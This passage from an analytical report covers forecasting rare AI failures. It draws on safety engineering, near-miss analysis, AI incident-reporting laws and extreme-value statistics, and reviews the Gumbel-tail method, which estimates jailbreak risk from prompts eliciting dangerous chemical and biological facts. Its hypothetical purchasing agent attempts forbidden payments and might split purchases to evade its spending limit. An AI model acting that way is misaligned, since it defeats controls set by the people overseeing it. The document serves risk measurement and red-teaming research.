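If a company considers 40 violations a year too many, it might add a second check that also misses 0.1% of attempts. If the two checks fail independently, both will miss one attempt in a million, and the company can expect one violation every 25 years. But real safeguards often share a weakness, so their failures aren't independent.

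Cottrell and colleagues allow for this with a quantity called the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its partner. If each of two safeguards fails with probability A, the chance that both fail is

U = (1 − β)A² + βA

The first term covers failures that coincide by chance, and the second covers failures in which a single cause defeats both safeguards. With A at 0.1% and β at 10%, U is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent checks. The second check then cuts violations from 40 a year to about four. Improving both checks helps less than it seems, because the second term soon dominates and shrinks only in proportion to A. The company would do better to make the checks different from each other, since two checks that use the same language model might both accept the same misleading invoice.

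The event that starts an accident can also weaken the safeguards against it. In the worked example, auxiliary feedwater fails with probability 0.00027 when emergency power is available and 0.12 when it is not, more than 400 times as high. The analysts knew about this link, so they could include it. According to *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021), the standard calculation of core damage rates cannot account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that challenge them, so it tends to underestimate those rates. At Fukushima, one earthquake and tsunami knocked out both the outside power and most of the backup power. A neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, avoided core damage because one of its four external power lines survived and its operators managed the emergency well.

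### Near-misses that look like successes

People who see a near-miss do not usually calculate a conditional probability. Many of them conclude that the system works.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Starting with the second flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had eroded the rings. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to accept the damage. On 28 January 1986, a joint on *Challenger* failed after a launch in near-freezing weather, and all seven astronauts died.

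Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, set out his criticism in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because tests suggested that a ring would still seal until the erosion was three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam was not designed to crack, so the crack shows that the designers misunderstood something, and the intact part is not a margin of safety. He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

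The engineers who argued about the cold on the evening before the launch looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, where the link with temperature was unclear. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four launches with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, but only three of the many warmer launches did. As with auxiliary feedwater, data on the failures were of little use without data on the occasions when nothing went wrong.

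Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge near-misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In one experiment, participants rated a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it escaped disaster only by luck, and some that it failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed, though all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm was likely. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to take the risk.

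The nuclear industry had ignored a warning of its own. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times and then stuck open, and the crew brought the plant under control. The NRC's analysts later estimated a one in 1,000 chance that the event would have become an accident. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

The purchasing agent's managers could make the same mistake by reading their 40 refused payments as proof that the check works. The refusals are weak evidence of that, but they are much better evidence of how often the agent attempts a forbidden payment, which is about once in every 250 tasks.

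### How AI incident schemes treat near-misses

The NRC's program depends on reports that plants must file by law. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at every plant, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Even so, the early analysts had to estimate how often plants lost their main feedwater, because the rules did not require plants to report it. AI developers have no comparable system yet.

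Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near-misses as incidents alongside events that caused harm, but note that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had passed laws requiring incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI.

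Those laws mostly leave out near-misses. China requires companies to report illegal content. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads" to harms such as death or major damage to property, although the European Commission's first draft, in 2021, also covered incidents that "might have led" to them. California's law, passed in September 2025, includes one kind of event that need not cause harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither the European nor the Californian definition would cover the purchasing agent's 40 refused payments.

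Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept a wider range of events but rely on volunteers to submit them. Wei and Heim find that these databases often lack the information needed to learn about safety, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies that run the systems.

None of these schemes provides a usable denominator. A Californian report must give the date of the incident and a short description, but not how many tasks the model had handled or how many times a safeguard had stopped the same behaviour. Requiring more detail could also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim point out that a system meant to help an industry learn tends to conflict with one meant to punish, since people report less when they fear a fine. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect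 confidential reports from pilots and other staff. This brings in many near-misses, but because the reports are voluntary, nobody can tell what share of all near-misses they represent.

For now, only the companies that run AI systems can supply the missing numbers. The purchasing agent's owner can count tasks, forbidden attempts and refusals from its own logs, and can test the permission check at any time. A regulator who receives only a report of each violation can't do either.

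## How do extreme-value models turn closeness scores into violation rates?

The auditors could test the purchasing agent's permission check separately because they knew it had to fail before an attempt could become a violation. Often nobody knows the steps that lead to a failure, but auditors can still score every run by how close it came to one. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, uses these scores to estimate how often runs will exceed a level that none has reached yet. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records.

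### The largest value in each block

The older method divides the data into equal-sized blocks, such as years of river records or batches of 100 tasks, and keeps only the highest value in each. A theorem that Fisher and Tippett published in 1928, and that Gnedenko later proved in full, describes how these maxima vary. It resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve almost regardless of how the values themselves vary. Maxima instead approach one of three standard patterns.

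The simplest case shows why. Suppose that a score exceeds any level x with probability e^(−x), so that high scores become rarer at a steady rate. The chance that a score exceeds ln n + x is then e^(−x)/n, and the chance that all n scores in a block stay below that level is

(1 − e^(−x)/n)^n

As n grows, this approaches the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−x)), which does not depend on n. A bigger block shifts the maximum up by ln n but leaves its spread unchanged.

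Other kinds of data lead to two other families, and one formula covers all three. The chance that a block's maximum stays below z is

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here the location μ sets where the curve sits, and the scale σ sets its spread. The shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out, so it matters most for estimates beyond the observed data.

| Shape parameter | Family | The far tail | Data that produce it |
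|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | Thins out roughly exponentially, with no upper limit in most cases | Exponential and normal distributions |
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | Thins out slowly, so very large values keep turning up | Power laws, such as the sizes of cities |
| ξ < 0 | Weibull | Stops at a fixed highest value | Values spread evenly up to a maximum |

### Scores above a threshold

Keeping one value per block wastes data. If the two highest scores of an audit fall in the same batch of 100 tasks, the analyst discards one and keeps a lower score from another batch. The peaks-over-threshold method instead keeps every score above a chosen high threshold u.

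In the 1970s Pickands, and Balkema and de Haan, proved the theorem behind it. Whenever block maxima settle into one of the three families, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a single formula, the generalized Pareto distribution, with the same shape parameter. Among scores that exceed u, the share that exceed it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

and when ξ is zero this becomes e^(−y/σ). To get a violation rate, the analyst sets y to the distance d between the threshold and the violation line, then multiplies by the share of all runs that exceeded the threshold, which is k out of n:

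violation rate ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When the shape ξ is negative, the tail ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If the violation line lies beyond that point, the estimated rate is exactly zero.

The analyst has to choose a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary runs, to which the theorem doesn't apply, but low enough to leave enough runs for the fit. To find one, analysts plot the average excess over the threshold and the estimated shape at a range of thresholds. Where the formula holds, the average excess changes in a straight line as the threshold rises, and the estimated shape stays about the same. Analysts look for the lowest threshold above which both are true, though careful analysts can disagree about where that is when the data are noisy.

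### The purchasing agent's scores

Suppose the auditors score each task by the largest order the agent placed without approval, as a share of the spending limit, so a score above 1 is a violation. Of the 10,000 tasks, 200 score above the threshold of 0.6. The best-fitting scale is 0.05, so these 200 orders average about 65% of the limit. The violation line is 0.4 above the threshold, or eight times the scale.

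If the shape is 0, the share of those high scores that reach the violation line is e^(−8), or about one in 3,000. Since 2% of tasks exceed the threshold, the violation rate is about 6.7 in a million, or 67 violations in a year of 10 million tasks. A shape of +0.1 gives about 560 violations a year. A shape of −0.1 makes the tail end at 1.1 times the limit and gives 0.02 violations a year, or about one every 50 years.

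The three shapes matter much less when the violation line is closer to the threshold.

| Distance from threshold to violation line | Violations a year, shape −0.1 | Shape 0 | Shape +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21,500 | 27,100 | 32,300 |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 3,700 | 6,900 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 67 | 560 |

At a distance of 0.1, the other two forecasts differ from the middle one by only about a fifth. But at that distance the audit would have contained about 27 violations, so the auditors would not need a model.

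The 200 scores cannot determine the shape. For shapes near zero, the standard error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of scores above the threshold, or 0.07 here. If the best estimate is 0, the data are compatible with shapes from about −0.14 to +0.14. With the scale held at 0.05, the forecasts then run from no violations to about 930 a year. The upper figure still improves on the 3,000 the auditors would have to allow if they knew only that none of the 10,000 tasks had a violation, provided the scores follow the formula as far as the violation line. An audit of 125,000 tasks, with 2,500 scores above the threshold, would narrow the range to about 13 to 190 violations a year.

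An analyst can also ask how high the worst score in a year is likely to be. The return level is the value that scores exceed on average once in m tasks:

return level = u + (σ/ξ) × [(mk/n)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ × ln(mk/n) when the shape is 0. For 10 million tasks, it is 95% of the spending limit with a shape of −0.1, 121% with a shape of 0, and 179% with a shape of +0.1. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the violation rates differ by a factor of about 27,000. A return level is therefore the steadier estimate, but it does not tell the company how many violations to expect.

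### What the theorems need

Both theorems assume that the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, although the results still hold under some dependence between neighbouring scores. An audit of routine office orders therefore cannot be used to estimate the tail for a year that also includes emergency purchases. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the forecast can be too low when the test misses a rare kind of failure that will occur in deployment.

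The maxima must also settle into a stable pattern as the sample grows, and for some kinds of data they never do. Maxima of counts that follow a Poisson distribution, such as the number of errors in a run, don't settle because the gaps between whole numbers never shrink. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes the general requirement as a process smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed.

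The theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, so they don't guarantee a good fit at the threshold an analyst actually uses. The normal distribution has a shape of 0 in the limit, but its tail thins out faster and faster, so a shape-0 formula overestimates it. Fitting that formula to the top 2% of a normal distribution makes the estimated chance of a value 5.2 standard deviations above the mean about 38 times too high. Schwarzer and Niekum list the exponential and gamma distributions among those whose tails do suit the formula.

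A good fit to the observed scores cannot confirm any of this beyond the highest score observed. To test the method in practice, researchers need to compare its forecasts with real counts of the rare event, which they can do in road safety.

### Crashes estimated from near-crashes

Road engineers define a traffic conflict as a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them changes course or speed. They score conflicts in seconds. Time to collision is how long the two have before they collide if neither reacts. Post-encroachment time is the gap between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. Analysts put a minus sign in front of both times, so that a higher score means greater danger and a crash scores zero.

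For decades engineers estimated crashes by multiplying counts of conflicts by a fixed ratio, much as safety managers did with Heinrich's triangle. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, extreme-value models need neither the ratio nor crash records, because they estimate crash risk from how much the closeness of encounters varies.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tested the idea on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They measured post-encroachment times from eight hours of video at each junction, fitted a model to the shortest times in every 15 minutes, and forecast crashes for four years. They left out four of their 16 junctions because those had too few close encounters. Their longer study, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, gives the results for the other 12.

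| Recorded daytime crashes in four years | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 18 | 36 |
| 7 | 387 |
| 7 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 |

Crash counts depend partly on chance, so Songchitruksa and Tarko calculated the range of long-run crash rates consistent with each count. Seven of the 12 forecasts fell within the 95% range. That tally is generous, because the model forecast zero crashes at six junctions, five of which had had crashes, and at least one of those five must be among the seven successes. Excluding the junction with the forecast of 387, the forecasts ranked the junctions well, with a correlation of 0.93 between forecast and recorded crashes.

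For the junction with 18 crashes, the model's 95% range for the forecast was 0 to 850. Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated by simulation that they would need three to six weeks of video, instead of eight hours, to match the precision of four years of crash records. As in the purchasing agent's case, the return levels had much narrower ranges, but nobody can convert a return level into a number of crashes.

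The two worst misses have different explanations. At the junction with a forecast of 387 crashes, traffic often backed up through the crossing at busy times, and cars crept past one another with very short gaps. The model treated a one-second gap in a slow queue as being as dangerous as one left by a driver running a red light. Songchitruksa and Tarko had already removed the slowest fifth of the crossings there and allowed the risk to vary with traffic, which lowered the forecast from 842 to 387. They could not remove every queue, because that would have implied that a congested junction was safe.

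At the junction with seven crashes and a forecast of zero, it rained during the afternoon rush hour on the day of filming. The gaps between cars grew longer when they should have shortened, probably because drivers were being careful. The eight hours of filming were therefore a poor sample of the four years.

The comparison was also not entirely blind. Songchitruksa and Tarko did not fit their models to the crash records, but when their simplest version forecast zero crashes at 12 of the original 16 junctions, they took this as evidence of a problem and refined it. An auditor whose AI system has no recorded violations would have no such warning.

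Later studies have found the same weaknesses. In *Transferability and seasonality in extreme value theory applications to road safety*, Orsini, Gecchele and colleagues compared forecast and recorded rear-end collisions on an Italian motorway. A model fitted to some sections worked very well on others with similar layout, traffic and weather, but a forecast from one short, continuous period of data could be far too high or too low.

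Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, report that the standard formula tends to predict more pedestrian crashes in Dhaka than occur. They attribute this to people there routinely crossing through moving traffic and accepting tiny gaps, so a gap that would be a narrow escape elsewhere is an ordinary crossing. They propose a formula that adjusts for these habits, but they had to know roughly how many crashes occurred to see that an adjustment was needed.

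### A test in simulation

AI auditors will often work with simulated tasks, so a recent British study of simulated traffic is especially relevant. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five junctions in Leeds with two driver models. One follows fixed rules for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and the other was trained by machine learning on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. Liu and colleagues ran five one-hour simulations of each junction with each model and scored the conflicts by time to collision. They then fitted the generalized Pareto formula and compared the crash forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023.

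The rule-following drivers produced no usable forecasts. Their times to collision clustered because the same rule kept producing the same gap. At four of the five junctions the estimated shape parameter was below −1, where the standard fitting method becomes unreliable, and at the fifth the forecast was zero. The machine-learning drivers produced a smoother spread of times, closer to that of real traffic. When Liu and colleagues fitted each hour separately and averaged the forecasts, all five junction forecasts fell within the 95% range for the recorded crashes.

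This is weaker evidence than it looks. The junctions had between one and eight recorded crashes in three years, so the ranges are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five. Pooling the five hours into a single fit ought to be more reliable, but when Liu and colleagues did this, only three forecasts stayed within their ranges. At one junction the forecast fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. The pooled tail there ended only about 0.03 seconds past the point of collision, so a tiny change in the fit could change the forecast from some crashes to none. Their printed formula also omits the hourly number of conflicts above the threshold, which the violation-rate formula requires, so some of the agreement may be luck.

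The machine-learning drivers sometimes crashed, so Liu and colleagues also tried counting the simulated crashes. This gave 47,304 crashes a year for one junction, where the true figure was 2.67, and zero for others. They suggest that the drivers had learned to get into and out of conflicts as people do, but had seen too few crashes in training to learn how people crash. A simulated purchasing environment could likewise produce realistic near-misses but unrealistic violations.

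### CLEVER, an early use in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers began using extreme-value theory in 2018 to measure how easily someone can fool an image classifier. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers wanted to know the size of the smallest change that would fool the classifier on a given picture. Attacking the classifier gives only an upper limit on that size, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change.

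Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower limit on how much a picture must change before a classifier changes its label. A classifier gives each possible label a number and picks the label with the highest. Suppose "panda" leads by 2, and no small change to the picture can reduce the lead by more than 10 per unit of change. Then any change smaller than 2/10, or 0.2 units, cannot change the label. The steepest rate, 10 in this case, is hard to find because there are endless possible pictures near the original. CLEVER samples batches of nearby pictures, measures the steepness at each, keeps the highest value from each batch, and fits the Weibull family to these maxima. It uses the upper end of the fitted curve as its estimate of the steepest rate.

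Ian Goodfellow, a researcher known for his work on such attacks, objected the same year that an estimate of a lower limit is not itself a limit. He showed that CLEVER can greatly overstate the robustness of a classifier whose steepness is misleading. For example, if a classifier begins by rounding its input, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between the flat parts. Nearly every sampled picture then has a steepness of zero, so CLEVER would rate the classifier as almost impossible to fool, although a small change could push a picture across a jump. More samples would not help, since almost none would land on a jump.

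Weng and colleagues responded with a version that uses a smooth approximation of the rounding step when measuring steepness. This works for a developer who can see inside the classifier and knows the step is there. Some of the same researchers also developed methods that calculate a guaranteed lower limit for certain networks without sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum credit CLEVER with bringing extreme-value fits to this field, and note that later researchers extended them to certifying robustness and estimating extreme quantiles.

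### What an AI closeness score needs

Road researchers have a natural score in time to collision. It varies continuously, everyone agrees that zero means a crash, and two cars cannot collide without it reaching zero. Even so, a short time to collision meant something different in a queue than at a red light. Most scores for AI systems meet these conditions less well.

An extreme-value model needs a fine-grained score. Many AI evaluations use a second language model as a judge, which might rate each run from 1 to 10 for how close it came to a violation, with 10 meaning that one occurred. Suppose that 180 of the 10,000 runs score 8, 20 score 9 and none score 10. If scores of 10 are nine times rarer than scores of 9, as 9s are than 8s, about two runs in 10,000 would score 10, or 2,200 violations a year. Like Heinrich's method, this assumes a fixed ratio between one kind of event and the next,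 with no reason to think that it continues. Fitting an extreme-value model to the same ratings would not help, because most of the scores are tied and none can exceed 10, so the fitted shape would mostly reflect the judge's scale. A rating out of 100 helps only if the judge uses the whole range and doesn't favour round numbers.

The violation line has to be at a known point on the scale, as it is when a violation is an order above a spending limit. For a judge's ratings, somebody has to check that runs rated 10 are violations and runs rated 9 are not, which is hard when there are no violations to look at. In the purchasing agent example with a shape of 0, lowering the line by 0.05 increases the forecast from 67 violations a year to 182, and raising it by 0.05 reduces the forecast to 25.

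The forecast also depends on the scale used for the scores. Suppose the 200 high scores follow the shape-0 formula exactly, but the auditors take the logarithm of each score before fitting that formula. The forecast rises from 67 violations a year to about 270, although the orders and the limit are the same. Chen, Johnsson and D'Agostino (2025) examine this problem for road conflicts in *The effect of data transformation on the severe event prediction*. A road engineer can choose between versions of a score by comparing their forecasts with crash records, but an AI auditor who has seen no violations needs another basis for choosing.

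The hardest condition to meet is that real violations must come from the same process that produces the high scores just below the line. This condition can fail even for a spending limit, which seems ideal because money is continuous and the line is exact. If an agent reliably stops just short of its limit, its scores bunch up below the line, and an extreme-value model fitted to them could forecast hundreds of violations that would never happen.

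Meanwhile, the real violations could come from runs with low scores. If the agent misreads a foreign-currency invoice, it may record a small order and then overspend by a wide margin, with no near-miss beforehand. If it splits a large purchase into five payments of 30% of the limit, each payment scores 0.3. The auditors could catch the split purchase by scoring the total paid to each supplier in a week. They could also score the amount the agent drafts before it checks its limit, which is less likely to cluster just below the limit. Neither score would catch the currency error.

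Limits on access are worse suited to the method. An agent either opens a confidential file or it doesn't, and opening 90% of the files it is allowed to see brings it no closer to opening a forbidden one. The number of attempts the file system refused is a better warning, but it counts precursors, so the auditors would do better to multiply it by the chance that the file system fails to refuse an attempt.

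Some AI failures suit a closeness score because the score itself defines them. Eshra and colleagues measure how far a model's response degenerates into repetition, using the share of its two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct. The score runs from 0 to 1 and a response fails if it reaches a set threshold, so the line is clear and higher scores are always closer to failure. They search for prompts that produce steadily higher scores and multiply the probabilities of the steps, rather than extrapolating a fitted tail. They warn that their results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of deployment rates, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

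For failures with no natural measure of distance, developers can use the elicitation probability as the closeness score, as the Gumbel-tail method does. It varies continuously and doesn't require a judge to rate how close a harmless response came to failure.

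## How can a small test forecast the worst request in a large deployment?

The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues scores each prompt by its elicitation probability, the chance that sampling one response to it produces the failure. The method uses the scores of m test prompts to predict the highest score among the n prompts of a deployment, where n is much larger than m. It assumes that both sets are drawn at random from the same pool, so it addresses the problem of a test that is too small, but not of one whose prompts come from a different pool.

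### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Imagine the whole pool of requests lined up in order of risk. Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds:

P[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n

p(x) is the elicitation probability of request x. Q(100) separates the riskiest 1% of requests from the rest. In its year of 10 million tasks, the purchasing agent should receive about one request at or above Q(10,000,000). A test of m prompts shows roughly where Q(n) lies for n up to m, and estimates for larger n are extrapolations.

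Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts of the deployment, and its forecast is Q(n). It matters most when someone is searching for a weak spot, because a person who finds the most effective jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) can send it repeatedly until it works.

Q(n) is a typical value for the worst prompt, not an upper bound. Each of the n prompts has a 1/n chance of reaching it, so the chance that none does is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. The worst prompt is therefore riskier than Q(n) about 63% of the time, even if the forecaster knows Q(n) exactly. A company that wanted a level the worst prompt had only a 5% chance of exceeding would have to use Q(19.5 × n), which for the purchasing agent means the one-in-195-million request.

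Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts that routinely cause the failure, meaning that their elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The forecast frequency is 1/n′, where n′ is the value at which Q(n′) equals the threshold.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues estimate aggregate risk by simulation. For each simulated prompt, they pick a random position in the ranking of prompts by failure probability. They use the measured probability if that position falls within the range of the test, and the forecast if it is rarer than anything in the test. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt looks dangerous. For example, a million prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing will produce about ten failures if each is run once.

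The purchasing agent's managers probably care most about the total number of violations. The expected total is the sum of all the elicitation probabilities, which the same simulation also produces.

### The Gumbel-tail method

The method first puts every elicitation probability p on a new scale:

ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms throughout. A probability of 0.0001 becomes −2.22, a probability of 0.001 becomes −1.93, and one half becomes 0.37. The new scale has no upper end, so a line drawn on it can run on for ever and still translate back into a probability below 1.

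The analyst then takes the ten highest scores in the test and gives each an estimate of S, the share of all prompts that would score higher. For the i-th highest of m scores, the estimate is i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues do not state this rule in their text, but Schwarzer and Niekum worked it out from the points in one of their figures. An ordinary least-squares fit through the ten points gives the line

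log S = aψ + b

in which a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. For a deployment of n prompts, the analyst sets S to 1/n and solves for the score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The formula in the original paper has a sign error, log n − b, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form. The last step converts ψ back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The Gumbel family predicts a straight line. Under a Gumbel curve with location μ and scale σ, the chance that a score exceeds ψ is 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/σ)). Far out in the tail, this is almost exactly e^(−(ψ − μ)/σ). Its logarithm is (μ − ψ)/σ, a line in ψ with slope −1/σ. The scores as a whole need not follow a Gumbel curve, as long as their maxima approach one.

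Extreme-value theory allows the maxima to approach two other families, and Jones and colleagues use an analogy to explain why they might approach this one. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its prediction error falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Searching more prompts for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so the logarithm of −log p for the riskiest prompt might fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They offer this as intuition rather than a derivation, so the case for the method has to rest on how well its forecasts have performed.

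Undoing one of the two logarithms in the straight line's equation gives a power law, in which −log Q(n) is a constant times n^(1/a). Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, so anyone can extend the forecast by hand.

### A forecast for the purchasing agent

Suppose the auditors choose 1,000 of their tasks and rerun each one until they know its elicitation probability. The ten highest probabilities lie along a line that runs from 0.0001, or 10^(−4), at the one-in-100 level to 0.001, or 10^(−3), at the one-in-1,000 level. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, so it has been multiplied by 0.75. Along this line, it will be multiplied by 0.75 again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

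| Number of tasks, n | Exponent | Forecast Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 0.054 |
| 10 million | 0.95 | 0.11 |

None of the tested tasks fails more than about once in 1,000 runs, yet the riskiest task of the year should fail about once in nine runs. There is a 5% chance that its failure rate will exceed 22%, which is twice as high. The same line also gives the behaviour frequency. About one task in 6.6 million should have an elicitation probability above 10%, so the company can expect one or two such tasks a year.

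The worst task adds very little to the number of violations. The forecast for the riskiest 1% of tasks adds up to about 54 violations a year. About 30 of these come from the roughly 10,000 tasks beyond the one-in-1,000 level, which the test barely reached, and most of those tasks fail less than once in 100 runs. The other 99% of tasks would add some violations too, but the test measures them directly. If the agent ran 10,000 tasks once each, there would be only about a 5% chance of a violation from the riskiest 1%, so an agent with this tail could easily have passed the original audit.

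The choice of scale affects the forecast a good deal. An analyst who plotted log p against log n would see the probability rise tenfold from 100 tasks to 1,000 and would extend that trend to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and then to 10 at 10 million tasks, which is impossible. A forecast made on the scale ψ cannot exceed 1. The two lines agree on the measured range but already differ by a factor of five at 100,000 tasks, where both still give valid probabilities, so the log p forecast is not obviously wrong.

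Small errors in the test's highest values also grow when extrapolated. If the one-in-100 value stays at 0.0001, changing the one-in-1,000 value from 0.001 to 0.002 makes the forecast for 10 million tasks 0.28, and changing it to 0.0005 makes the forecast 0.03. Fitting the line to the ten highest values reduces the effect of any one of them, but the forecast still depends on those ten tasks, and the other 990 matter only because their values are lower.

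### Tests on dangerous instructions

Checking a forecast requires knowing what happened in the deployment, so Jones and colleagues made deployments small enough to measure in full. For each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out one key fact. They threw away prompts that already contained the answer.

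In most of the experiments, the elicitation probability is the chance that the model replies with one particular sentence stating the fact, such as how to produce a named gas. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can compute the sentence's exact probability in a single pass instead of sampling thousands of answers. The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which were not trained to act as assistants.

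To test forecasts of worst-query risk, they divided the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They made a forecast from each test set and compared it with the highest probability in its deployment set. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the ψ scores in the test set instead of a line to the top ten. If the baseline did equally well, fitting the tail separately would be unnecessary.

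They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so that an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, yet 72% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of roughly 2,500. The method does not flag these useless forecasts.

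Jones and colleagues' summary for Anthropic gives a better-known, higher figure: 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. That is one favourable combination of sizes, and the paper's detailed results have no test set of exactly 900 prompts. Going from 100 test prompts to 1,000 cut the average error of the Gumbel-tail method by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but that of the log-normal method by only 0.08. With 1,000 test prompts, the error stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude as the deployment grew from 10,000 prompts to 90,000.

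The direction of the errors matters as much as their size, because a forecast that is too low makes a deployment look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that both are biased, because a balanced method would be too low half the time. But the Gumbel-tail method forecasts Q(n), and even an exact value of Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time, so the method leans further towards caution than the comparison with 50% suggests.

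For behaviour frequency they used a different probability, because the fixed sentences were almost never likely enough to cross a high threshold. They gave the model the start of the sentence and measured the chance that it would supply the crucial word. An attacker could do the same only through an interface that lets users write the opening of the model's reply. For each substance they drew 1,000 random test sets and set thresholds from 10% to 90%. They made forecasts only where fewer than one prompt in m was above the threshold, so a test of m prompts would typically have contained none.

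The Gumbel-tail forecasts of this frequency were off by a factor of about six on average, and the log-normal forecasts by about 4,500. The log-normal method also got worse with more test prompts. When a bell curve is slightly too low in the tail, its probability estimate is only moderately wrong, but its estimate of the number of prompts needed to reach a given threshold becomes enormous.

When Jones and colleagues averaged the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many test sets, the error halved, to 0.38. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore came from which prompts happened to be in the test. A developer with only one test set has no other forecasts to average, so an error of 0.8 is more realistic.

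The deployments used to measure aggregate risk had up to 500,000 prompts. Each substance had only 100,000 distinct prompts, so the larger deployments reused some, which slightly understates the true risk. The experiment also confirmed that an attacker who sends enough prompts does not need a good jailbreak, because the chance of getting the target sentence at least once became high even though no prompt produced it reliably.

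### From fixed sentences to real answers

The weakness of the shortcut is that the same dangerous fact can be put in hundreds of ways, so a model might be quite likely to reveal it while being very unlikely to use the chosen sentence. The forecasts above concern sentences with probabilities so small that the average error in plain probability was under 0.02 for both methods.

Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each substance, they used 10,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each, or 500 where fewer than ten prompts had produced any failure. An answer counted as a failure if it contained the crucial word. They kept only the substances for which no prompt in a first batch of 100 had an elicitation probability above 50%, since a developer who has already seen a reliable jailbreak doesn't need a forecast.

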